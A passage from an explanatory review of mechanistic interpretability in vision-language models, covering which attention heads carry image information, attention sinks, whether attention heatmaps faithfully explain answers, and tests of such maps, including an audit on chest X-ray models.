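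They therefore checked the ranking in two more ways. In the first, they blocked all heads and restored them from the highest coefficient down until the logit passed 0.8. In the second, they started with the intact model and blocked heads in the same order until the logit fell below 0.2. Head attribution needed fewer heads in both tests than rankings based on removing single heads or on attention to the image. Destroying the answer took considerably more heads than restoring it, and the difference grew with model size, as one would expect if the heads are redundant.

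The important heads lie mostly in the middle to later layers. Some matter for nearly every picture and others only for certain kinds of object. Similar heads matter for pictures of similar objects, even when one picture is a photograph and the other a sketch. Rewording the question also made little difference. For each of nine alternative prompts, the coefficients had an average similarity of at least 0.91 to those for the original prompt, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

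The output of some of these heads is already close to words. For a picture of a dog, applying the logit lens to the output of head 22 in layer 15 gave "dog", "fetch" and "beach" among the top words. Other heads gave only background words or nothing readable.

Kim and colleagues list the top five heads for each of three example pictures, ten different heads in all. These are all in layers 14 to 20, the same range as the twelve picture-dependent heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues found in this model. However, none of the ten appears in the other team's table, and the two best localization heads are not among the ten. Three examples are a small sample, and two unrelated selections of this size from those layers would share less than one head on average. Differences in method may also explain the lack of overlap. Golovanevsky and colleagues offered the model two options and replaced a head's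 entire output, including what it had taken from the text, while Kim and colleagues asked an open question and changed only what the heads could read from the image.

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation across the model's heads between a head's coefficient and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. A head's total attention to the image is therefore not a reliable measure of its importance.

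Their measure of attention is coarse, though. It averages over all the text tokens in the prompt, about 20, while their own experiments found that the image information went almost entirely to three tokens at the end. It also does not distinguish between parts of the picture. Park and colleagues selected heads by their attention from the written answer to the correct region, and those heads mattered a great deal. Attention can therefore help find important heads if one knows in advance which tokens and which region to look at.

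### Naming, locating and relating

Schaumlöffel and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few heads had large effects and nearly all the others had effects close to zero. They patched one head at a time, using 50 of their photographs and copies without the object. They measured how well each patch restored the model's confidence in the right box and, separately, in the right answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the object was there. The influential heads clustered in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5-8B.

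This is consistent with the results from head attribution. Schaumlöffel and colleagues restored heads in a run that lacked the object, while the LLaVA experiments removed one head at a time from a run that had it. Duplicate heads show up only when heads are restored.

The task matters too, since locating an object relied on a more concentrated set of heads than recognising it did. Kim and colleagues tested only naming. A model needs four fairly exact numbers to write a box, but it can produce the word "dog" by combining many partial clues. This may explain why masking 20 visual retrieval heads ruins written boxes but leaves a good share of other answers intact.

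Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that locating and recognising depend on largely separate heads. The two tasks shared only two of their ten most influential heads in the LLaVA models and one in InternVL. In LLaVA-7B, however, they shared 20 of their top 50, far more than the two or three expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads.

That overlap weakens another of their conclusions. When they removed the heads most important for recognition, localization also got much worse. They take this to mean that the model first identifies the object and then works out its extent. But removing the top 5 per cent of recognition heads from LLaVA-7B, about 51 heads, would also remove around 20 of the 50 most important localization heads. Losing those shared heads could explain the drop in localization even if the model does the two tasks in no fixed order. Their layer knockout experiments separately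 provide some support for the sequence, because both tasks used the same earlier layers and localization also needed additional layers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, applied the same methods to spatial relations. The model is given a picture of two objects, such as a mug to the left of a plate, and chooses their relation from four options. They replaced the image tokens on one object (the target) with an average token. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score for locating the target fell from 84.5 to 19.6 per cent, while relation accuracy fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 per cent. When they also replaced the surrounding tokens, the location score fell to 2.6 per cent and relation accuracy to 89.7 per cent. They conclude that a model can judge a relation without knowing an object's exact boundaries.

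The result for Qwen may have a simpler explanation. The plate was still visible, and with only two objects in the scene, a plate on the right suggests that the other object is on the left. The experiment removed one object at a time, so it does not rule this out. The smallest LLaVA model provides no evidence either way, because its accuracy on relations was already at chance before any intervention (24.8 per cent with four options).

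Liu and colleagues found little overlap between the heads most important for locating an object and those most important for judging a relation. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two tasks shared two of their top ten heads and three of their top 50. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 784 heads would also share about three, so the overlap seems no greater than chance except for a couple of heads at the very top. Removing the heads most important for localization still reduced accuracy on relations considerably, so a task can apparently depend on heads that individually do little to restore performance on it.

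In a second example from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Liu and colleagues found that patching single heads had weak, spread-out effects on localization, but localization collapsed when Park and colleagues masked 20 heads together. The model may need several heads at once to write a correct box, and studies that only patch single heads would miss such a group.

Some heads had negative scores, meaning that patching them made the right answer less likely. Removing these heads usually lowered accuracy gradually and did not consistently improve performance, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that a head is harmful. It probably reflects a mismatch between that head's output from the original picture and the other heads' outputs from the edited one.

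### Where such heads come from

Visual retrieval heads seem to come largely from the language model. Park and colleagues compared pairs of models that share a language model but differ in their vision encoders and training on images, such as Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, which are both based on Llama 3. They found the top 20 heads in one model and masked the heads at the same positions in the other. Accuracy on written boxes fell from 68.8 to 0.0 per cent in Magma and from 85.8 to 5.8 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT. Kim and colleagues also found that the important heads are in similar places in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which share a language model.

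Training on text may therefore determine which heads are suited to looking things up, and the model may then learn to use them during training on images. However, masking the heads that find passages in a text did less damage to written boxes, so the two sets of heads are not identical.

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to study how heads of this kind can form. Their main data are transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what is happening. Every word has two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model has to learn the connection between "horse" in a note and "horse" in a sentence by predicting the next token.

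To measure whether it has learned this, the team uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. They compare the surprisal of a spoken word after a note that mentions the matching thing with its surprisal after a note that mentions something else:

gain = surprisal after a mismatched note − surprisal after the matching note

If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after a note about a book and 0.05 after a note about a toy, the gain is log(0.20/0.05), or about 1.39. The team averages this gain over 100 nouns, each with ten sentence templates and 99 mismatched words, and tracks the average during training.

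The gain became positive in Transformers, the architecture behind all the models discussed so far, and counts of which words occur together could not fully explain it. The link between note and word was concentrated in the middle layers, where some heads carry information from the matching note to the position where the model is about to produce the word. Wu and colleagues call these aggregate heads. In one example, a note says that a child painted a picture of a horse, and the child then says "my favorite animal is the". The model's only aggregate head, head 8 of layer 7, connects "horse" in the note to the last position and makes the spoken "horse" more likely.

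Their maps show saliency, which is each attention value weighted by how sensitive the model's error is to it. A head that attends strongly to the horse without affecting the prediction gets a low value. This avoids the main weakness of selecting heads by attention alone, but saliency only estimates a head's effect, while an intervention would measure it.

The result does not depend on attention. Mamba-2, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, also learned the link. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, did not, possibly because it compresses all its input into a state that it cannot search by content.

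The "environment" in the transcripts consists of words, which are tidier than image patches, so the team repeated the experiment with conversations about photographs. They used an image encoder that had never been trained on text and found similar trends. In both versions the environment and the speech share one sequence, as in a joint-attention model, so it is unclear whether separate cross-attention layers would develop aggregate heads in the same way.

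## Whether an attention map explains an answer

Even when a head influences the answer, a heatmap of its attention weights may not explain that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. A heatmap can look convincing without being faithful. For example, a model might write "dog" because of a lead and a food bowl in the picture, even though the heatmap is brightest over the dog.

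People who read heatmaps as explanations usually reason as follows. Text takes in the picture through attention, and the weights set how much of each patch goes into the mixture, so the bright patches must be the part of the picture that the answer came from. This reasoning relies on five assumptions:

1. A patch with a larger weight contributes more to the answer.
2. The image token for a patch describes that patch.
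3. The map depends on the question.
4. With different attention, the model would have given a different answer.
5. Averaging the maps of several heads keeps the information that matters.

All five can fail, though some fail less badly than critics of attention maps suggest.

### Weight and contribution

In the earlier three-patch example, a head gave the patches weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The patches also have different value vectors, some of which may help the answer more than others. Suppose that one unit of weight raises the logit of the right answer by 0.1 on the first patch, 3.0 on the second and 0.5 on the third.

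| Patch | Weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 8% |
| Second | 0.24 | 3.0 | 0.720 | 87% |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 5% |

A heatmap would show the first patch as by far the brightest, although the second supplies nearly all of the evidence.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that this happens in text models. They wrote a head's output as a sum of vectors:

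output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + … + αₙf(xₙ)

Kobayashi and colleagues measured each token's contribution by the length of αf(x) instead of by α alone, where α is the token's attention weight and f(x) is its value vector after the head's final matrix. Earlier studies of BERT, a text-only model, had found very large weights on punctuation and on the tokens that separate passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that f(x) is short for these tokens, which offsets much of their weight. For the separators, the rank correlation between α and the length of f(x) was −0.69.

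For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 per cent around their average, so the weights were a reasonable guide to how much a head took from an ordinary word. The serious errors came from a few special tokens.

Image tokens can behave like those separators. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the team that identified localization heads, studies such tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few image tokens receive high attention weights whether the text token is "knife" or "cup". These visual attention sinks have extreme values in the same two entries of the hidden state as the start-of-text token. They add much less to the text tokens' hidden states than random image tokens do, and hiding them from the text tokens barely affects performance.

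About 90.5 per cent of the sinks lay in the background of photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, but so did 82.9 per cent of all image tokens. A token's position is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it is a sink.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured how much of an attention map such tokens can take up. They tested ten models on V\*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the average attention for an image token. In four of the models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B, sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output, measured by vector length.

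The same paper also found that a token becomes a sink when its key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the text token that serves as the model's main sink. When the researchers gave that key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention to the image. A patch can therefore be bright on an attention map regardless of what it shows.

Some sinks, however, are not empty. In most layers of Gemma-4, text can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, and the text sink is too far back for the question tokens to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size and they dominate the attention output of those layers. Some models have almost no visual sinks. In InternVL3-8B, visual sinks received 2 per cent of the attention to the image.

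All ten models use joint attention, so when the image contains nothing relevant to a head, the head can put its weight on text. A cross-attention head can only put its weight on the image, so attention sinks could be at least as much of a problem there. The uninformative patches that receive very high attention in BLIP appear to be an example.

### Tokens that describe more than their patch

A patch of sky highlighted in an attention map may carry useful information about another part of the image, because vision encoders mix information across patches. A few tokens hold information from well beyond their neighbouring patches. Darcet and colleagues (2024) studied such tokens in vision transformers, which have unusually large vector norms, and added spare tokens called registers to take over their role.

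Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, followed such tokens into the language model of LLaVA-7B. Most image tokens left the encoder with a length below 60, but three to five per picture exceeded 100. Each of these long tokens received on average 1.13 per cent of the attention while the model wrote its answer, about seven times as much as an ordinary image token.

Luo and colleagues examined what the long tokens contain by running image tokens through the language model without letting them exchange information, then converting the results into words. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the long tokens mostly gave words for the main subject, and ordinary tokens did so far less often. With only the long tokens, the model did well on questions about the whole picture, while removing them helped with questions about local details. Attention to a long token could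 therefore contribute to the answer "cat" even if the heatmap highlights a corner of the carpet.

LLaVA also has the sinks that Kang and colleagues describe, and these received a similar share of attention (1.27 per cent each). The two kinds have extreme values in different entries of the hidden state, so a researcher can tell them apart by inspecting the hidden state, but not from the heatmap alone.

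*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) disputes part of this account. It reports that the language model makes little use of the encoder's long tokens, and that different image tokens become the model's sinks. These sink tokens are nearly the same for every picture before the language model's first layer (similarity above 0.95), so they can carry little information about any particular picture.

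A comparison by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the strongest sinks depend on the language model rather than the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks held 2 per cent of the attention to the image in one and 24 per cent in the other. This does not rule out the smaller effect in LLaVA, where the long tokens received only about seven times the usual attention. The studies may partly concern different tokens.

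The best evidence for attention maps comes from the experiment in which Kim and colleagues also found useful background tokens. They applied head attribution to image tokens instead of heads, which gave each token a coefficient for its effect on the logit of the right answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these coefficients had a correlation of 0.70 with the attention weights, so a linear fit on the weights would explain about half of the variation in the coefficients (0.70² = 0.49).

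Only some of the tokens on the object contributed to the answer, and many tokens with high attention weights contributed little. Kim and colleagues suggest that some of these were sinks and that others held information that did not help to name the object.

A correlation of 0.70 suggests that the maps have some value as explanations, but it probably overstates how much. Most of a picture's 576 tokens may have both a low weight and a negligible effect, which would raise the correlation even if the map ranked the bright patches poorly. The task was also favourable, because a map is likely to be bright on a photograph's main object even if it does not respond to the question. The figure comes from a weighted attention map, so it may not hold for a plain average over heads.

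### Maps that hardly change with the question

If a model produces the same attention map over a photograph for "What colour is the dog?" and "Is it raining?", the map cannot explain why the answers differ.

Llama 3.2 Vision seems to come close to this. Its attention to the image varies little between layers. When Lee and colleagues added up the attention weights of all the heads in each cross-attention layer of the 11B model, nearly every text token attended to the same image tokens.

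They used this to make the model more efficient. At the first cross-attention layer, their method ranks the image tokens for each head by the total weight they receive from the prompt and keeps, for example, the top 15 per cent. The later cross-attention layers receive only the tokens kept for at least one head. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of discarding half of the tokens.

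| Image tokens kept | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| Selected by attention (41 to 49%) | 71.4 | 1,669.1 | 47.3 | 88.3 |
| Every second token | 71.8 | 1,627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Random half | 67.0 | 1,537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

Selection by attention clearly beats random selection, so the weights contain information about which tokens matter. Its advantage over keeping every second token is smaller. It scores slightly lower on SEED-Bench, though with fewer tokens, and higher on MME and on LLaVA-Bench, which requires longer answers. The MMVP score comes from a setting in which each head selects 20 per cent. At 15 per cent it is 45.3, just below the score for every second token. Neighbouring image patches often hold similar information, so part of the method's success must come from this redundancy.

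The experiment shows that the model can do without most of the image tokens that receive little attention in the first cross-attention layer, but not that the high-attention tokens are the evidence for a particular answer. The method keeps over 40 per cent of the image tokens, and if text tokens attend to much the same places regardless of what the text says, it would keep much the same image tokens for another question. With only about 14 per cent of the image tokens left, the scores fell to 62.3 on SEED-Bench and 33.0 on MMVP.

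The model may still use the question even if the attention map does not change with it. A head could bring in the same mixture of information about fur colour and weather each time, and the text-only layers could then use whichever part is needed to answer the question. A few heads may also respond to the question, but their changes could be too small to see in the sum over all 32. Lee and colleagues did not examine heads separately in this analysis.

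In joint-attention models, how much an attention map depends on the prompt varies with layer depth. *SAGE* (2026) compares maps for three prompts about one picture. The early and final layers attend to nearly identical regions each time, while the regions the middle layers attend to change with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues take their maps from two layers near the middle of the network because those maps change most with the question.

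Attention to the image also depends on the word being processed. Kang and colleagues counted the heads that attend strongly to the image without directing most of that attention to sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B had more of these heads for the first piece of the word "Subway", which it had to take from the picture, than for "in", which it could infer from the question.

An attention map from a middle layer, taken at a word that depends on the picture, is most likely to reflect the question. A user can check this by asking a second question about the same picture and comparing the two maps.

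### When different weights give the same answer

If a heatmap shows why the model gave its answer, very different attention weights should have led to a different answer. Researchers debated this in 2019 using text classifiers, such as models that predict whether a film review is positive. In these models, a recurrent network processes the text, a single attention layer gives each word a weight, and the weighted sum determines the prediction.

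Jain and Wallace started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but barely changed the prediction. Such weights were easy to find, and they concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which recounts the debate, notes that Serrano and Smith also scrutinised the use of attention for interpretation in the same year as Jain and Wallace.

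Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights for two reasons. First, a trained part of the model computes the weights, and the rest of the model learned to use them. Jain and Wallace replaced them by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Second, even if other weights would give the same prediction, the original ones could still be one of several explanations. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so 179 weights feed into one yes-or-no decision, and many combinations will give the same result.

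Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets the score barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those tasks could not show whether attention explains an answer. On a task about diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also trained rival models to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible from the original's. They succeeded, but the rival models' attention weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found by hand. To compare the two sets of weights, they gave each to a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows how well this simpler model classified the texts, where 1 is perfect.

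| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three tasks, so they are not arbitrary. On the anaemia task, the rival's weights were just as useful. This test shows that the weights pick out informative words, but it does not show that the original model based its predictions on those words.

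Jain and Wallace's worry is more serious for a vision-language model, because a single map covers only one head or layer, and other components may carry the same information or change it afterwards. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies to anyone who overwrites attention weights by hand and treats the result as the model's normal behaviour.

An experimenter could also adapt their equal-weights test to one cross-attention layer of Llama 3.2 Vision by giving each of the 1,601 image tokens a weight of 1/1,601, so that the text receives a plain average of the value vectors. If the answers stayed the same, where that layer attends would not explain them. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving all image attention onto one random token. This was harmless in the first two layers but not from about layer 9. By this standard, a map from the middle layers is more likely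 to explain an answer than one from the first layers, which explains very little.

Zhang and colleagues recently changed attention maps with almost no effect on the answers. They removed the sinks by shifting the sinks' keys along the direction of the text sink's key, back to the typical value for image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest share of image attention on any one token fell from 25 to 4 per cent. The most attended image token was never on the object in question before the change, but was on it in 47 per cent of the pictures afterwards. Even so, 99 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

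This result is milder than Jain and Wallace's, though it may look like a confirmation of it. The freed attention went to the text sink, and the attention on the object hardly changed. The object stood out only because the sinks no longer received more attention than it did. The two maps therefore differ mainly on tokens that contribute little, and the experiment does not show that the model could have attended anywhere and given the same answer. Gemma-4-12B does use its visual sinks, and the same change altered about 15 per cent of its answers.

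### Averaging over heads and layers

Many published heatmaps average the weights of all the heads in a layer, which can hide a head that focuses on the relevant object. In a layer with 32 heads, for example, one head might put 0.80 of its weight on a dog, while the other 31 each put 0.30 on the same patch of sky and 0.02 on the dog. In the average, the patch of sky would have a weight of 0.29 and the whole dog 0.04.

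Averaging can also combine heads with opposite patterns. Of the three BLIP heads that consistently affect the answer, one attends to the object and another attends away from it. Their average map would be flatter than either one.

Even in Llama 3.2 Vision, where the combined map looks uniform, the heads select partly different image tokens. Lee and colleagues kept 41 per cent of the image tokens on SEED-Bench. They would have kept 15 per cent if all 32 heads had selected the same 15 per cent, and over 99 per cent if each head had selected its 15 per cent at random. The heads therefore overlap a great deal, but averaging them hides their remaining differences.

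The experiments on localization heads showed that choosing a few heads works better than averaging them all. Kang and colleagues choose heads another way. They discard those that place less than 0.2 of their weight on the image, then rank the rest by the share of their image attention that goes to tokens other than sinks. The top heads tended to focus on the relevant region. Blocking their attention to the image also harmed performance more than doing the same to random heads, so the ranking also reflects how important the heads are to the model. A head's total attention to the image, by contrast, does not correlate with its importance.

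The choice of layer can matter even more. Kobayashi and colleagues studied a German-to-English translation system in which each English word attends to the German sentence. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight and compared these matches with those made by people. The error averaged 68.5 across the layers but was 29.8 in the best layer. Using vector lengths instead of weights lowered the error in the best layer to 25.0, a much smaller improvement than that from choosing the right layer.

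The layers also differed in which English word their attention matched. When the system had just read "a" and was about to write "student", earlier layers attended to the German word for "a" and later layers to the German word for "student". If attention to images works the same way, a map taken just before a model writes "brown" might show what the previous word referred to, depending on the layer.

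### Maps that measure contribution

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to repair attention-based explanations after the 2019 dispute, including the use of vector lengths. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry whether attention is faithful when saliency measures already estimate how strongly the output depends on each part of the input.

A gradient-weighted map combines the two ideas. For every head and patch, it multiplies the attention weight by the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to that weight:

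score = weight × (change in the answer's logit per unit of weight)

In the three-patch example, the gradients are 0.1, 3.0 and 0.5, so the scores are 0.067, 0.720 and 0.045. These equal the contributions in the table, and the second patch becomes the brightest. The approach is related to Grad-CAM, an older method for image classifiers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) point out in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* that Grad-CAM explains a choice among fixed classes, whereas each word a generative model writes needs its own explanation.

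Weighting attention by gradients fixes several problems with raw attention maps. An attention sink with a near-zero value vector gets a low score. A head that does not affect the answer gets low scores everywhere, so it no longer dominates the others when the maps are added. The map is also specific to an answer, because the gradients for "brown" differ from those for "black" even though the attention weights are the same. Vector lengths can't provide this specificity, since a patch may contribute a long vector that has no effect on the choice between the two colours.

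But a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. If two heads bring in the same fact and either one is enough, slightly reducing one hardly lowers the logit, and both may get low scores. The same redundancy hides heads when experimenters remove them one at a time. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite research showing that gradient-based scores can fail to predict a model's behaviour. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a gradient used alone, without the weight, does not account for the size of what it would multiply.

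Kim and colleagues' method avoids this problem by removing image tokens outright and in many combinations. However, it needs many runs for every picture, so it is better suited to checking other maps than to everyday use.

An easier repair is to remove only the sinks. Zhang and colleagues used the attention map of Qwen3-VL-8B to choose which part of a picture to enlarge. With the raw map, the selected window missed the object the question was about 78 per cent of the time. Removing the sinks reduced this to 10 per cent. The raw map had evidently marked the object too, but a few tokens with much more attention obscured it. The experiment tested where the map points, not how much each patch contributed to the answer.

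Esmaeilkhani and Latecki do not use attention weights. Their map, Angular Relevance, scores each image token by the cosine of the angle between its vector after the last layer and the vector the model uses to produce a given word, so tokens with unusually long vectors gain no advantage. They tested it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on phrases that refer to objects in photographs. When they replaced the highest-scoring patches, as many as the object covered, with an average patch, accuracy fell from 91.8 to 77.4 per cent. Replacing the same number of random patches lowered it to 87.6 per cent.

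Random patches are an easy comparison because many of them miss the object. Angular Relevance's advantage nearly disappears when it is compared with attention from well-chosen heads. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and a separate tool to refine the outlines, Angular Relevance scored 75.1 on the RefCOCO validation set and localization heads scored 74.2. On the RefCOCOg test set, which has longer phrases, localization heads scored 68.1 and Angular Relevance scored 66.4.

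Angular Relevance also measures what the image tokens resemble after the last layer, rather than what information the text took from the image, because no text token can attend to an image token after that layer. The method has no direct equivalent in Llama 3.2 Vision, where image tokens do not pass through the language model's layers.

None of these maps corrects for the vision encoder's mixing of information from different patches, because they all show an image token's score at the position of its original patch. To find out which part of the photograph affected the answer, an experimenter has to change the pixels before they enter the encoder.

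## Tests of attention maps against the model's answers

Changing an image's pixels shows whether an attention map marks the evidence that an answer depended on. It doesn't show whether a user can tell from the map that the answer is wrong. For example, a model can misread a clock even when the map correctly marks the dial as the evidence it used.

### Covering what the map marks

In a deletion test, the experimenter asks the model a question, covers the image patches where the attention map is brightest, and asks again. If the map marks the evidence, covering those patches should change the answer more often than covering other patches.

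Covering part of a picture lowers accuracy somewhat whichever patches are covered, so the comparison with other patches is essential. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. It gets 68 per cent right with the brightest 30 per cent of patches covered, and 71 per cent right with a random 30 per cent covered. Nine of the 12 points lost in the first case come from covering that much of the picture, and only three from the choice of patches.

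The random cover should also have a similar shape, because a solid block can hide a whole dog, while the same number of scattered patches leaves its outline visible. A stricter control would use the model's map for a different question about the same picture. If covering the area marked by that map harms the answer equally, both maps mark a part of the picture that matters in general, and neither explains the particular answer. What fills the covered area may also matter, since a grey square is unlike most training pictures. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) warns that measures of saliency maps can depend on how researchers implement them.

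A deletion test can also miss evidence the model uses. If a shop's name appears on both the sign and the door, covering the sign may not change the model's answer, even if the model normally gets the name from the sign.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, masked the 30 per cent of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points in PaliGemma-3B. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features. They report no comparison run with a random 30 per cent of patches masked, so the result does not show how much of the drop depended on which patches were masked.

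*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) included a control that masked random image regions. Its model, DLR, builds on Qwen3-VL-8B and answers in steps. The model writes down something it needs to check in the picture, and a separate module, the visual grounder, turns the relevant image content into 32 vectors. The model then continues writing with those vectors in its input. On V\*, masking the regions that the grounder attended to most lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points.

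About 41 points of the loss therefore depended on where the mask went. V\* tends to produce a large contrast because its questions concern small details that a random mask usually misses. Even so, the grounder's map clearly identifies the regions needed to answer the questions. The 6.1 points are also a reason to discount the drops Mann and colleagues found, although the models and questions differ.

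The result does not carry over to ordinary attention heads, because Zhu and colleagues trained the grounder to find evidence. They first trained it alone, so that its output would resemble the language model's representation of the correct answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, they rewarded its attention directly:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + 0.1 × e^(−D)

Here D measures how far the grounder's attention map is from a map made by SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The reward is zero if the answer is wrong, however good the map is. An ordinary head in LLaVA learns only through its effect on the words the model predicts, with no separate reward for attending to the right place.

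Removing the reward for attention lowered accuracy on V\* only from 83.8 to 82.6 per cent. Repeating the masking test on the version without this reward would show whether the reward makes the map faithful. The underlying Qwen model can also access the picture through its own self-attention, and masking a region removes the evidence from both self-attention and the grounder. The test therefore does not show that the evidence reached the answer through the grounder.

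### An audit on chest X-rays

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested attention maps from models that answer questions about chest X-rays. The main model was MedGemma-4B, in its original form and with two kinds of fine-tuning, one limited to layers 15 to 19 and one covering all 34 layers. The study also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, which specialise in X-rays, and the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Two conventional X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps served as controls, because if they failed too, the tests might be impossible to pass.

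The audit had three tests:

1. On 637 cases, they compared the attended area with boxes that radiologists had drawn, and with boxes of similar size in the wrong place.
2. On 643 images, they measured how much of each map fell inside a radiologist's outline of the finding, and how often its brightest point did.
3. They covered each patch in turn, 256 per picture for most models, and recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between answers. They then checked whether patches with more attention had larger effects.

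The original MedGemma failed the first test, scoring 0.037 for the true boxes, 0.042 for shifted boxes and 0.052 for boxes placed far away. Fine-tuning did not change this pattern. The table gives results from the other two tests. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that patches have the same order whether ranked by attention or by effect.

| Model | Brightest point inside the outline (%) | Rank correlation between attention and effect |
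|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 7.2 | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, layers 15 to 19 tuned | 21.0 | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | 42.9 | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0 | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.2 | +0.137 |

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation means little, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time. Covering a patch of the image could therefore hardly have affected the answer, so there was little effect for the attention to match.

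CheXagent does not expose its attention to the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested only its answers. They compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box with the effect of covering a random area of the same size. The effects did not clearly differ on one dataset, but on another, covering the radiologist's box had a much larger effect. A model's answer can therefore depend on the right region even when no attention map is available.

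Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that none of the vision-language models has a faithful heatmap, while the classifiers pass. Their results support the conclusion about the vision-language models better than the one about the classifiers. No vision-language model's map had more than 22 per cent of its weight inside the outline, but one classifier's map had only 20.9 per cent, slightly less than the fully tuned MedGemma's 21.4. That classifier's brightest point was inside the outline in 37.5 per cent of cases, also less often than the fully tuned MedGemma's.

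The paper gives no rank correlations for the classifiers, but it reports a related test that uncovers a picture gradually, starting with the patches that have the highest values in the map. One classifier's map scored 0.024 higher than a random order on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls this a real effect, yet it calls the differences for the vision-language models, which also range up to 0.024, uniformly small.

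Attention was close to unrelated to the measured effects on both datasets. The three MedGemma versions had correlations of 0.05 to 0.06 on the second, so the negative correlations on the first don't mean that the models consistently attend to the wrong places.

The third test may partly explain that result. An enlarged heart spans many patches, so covering one patch barely affects the evidence, and the measured effects could be mostly noise. Gradient-based maps also disagreed with the measured effects. In MedGemma, their correlations with the absolute size of the effects ranged from −0.19 to −0.28. Gradients measure sensitivity, so these maps should have matched the effects better than attention did if the effects were a good standard.

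The first test averaged the attention maps over all heads in layers 10 to 20, which can hide a useful head. The audit is good evidence against showing doctors an averaged heatmap from these models, but it does not show whether a few well-chosen heads would do better.

### Rival maps

A map need not come from attention at all. *AnswerMap* (2026) builds one by asking the model further questions. The method cuts the picture into, for example, eight rows and eight columns and shows the model each strip alone. For each strip, it asks whether the thing in the user's query is there and records the probability of "yes". The score of a cell is

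cell score = probability for its row × probability for its column

Each cell's score is its row's score multiplied by its column's score. If the third row gets 0.9 and the fifth column gets 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 questions, whereas covering one cell at a time takes 65. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol. When an image contains two matching objects, the map also gives high scores to the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

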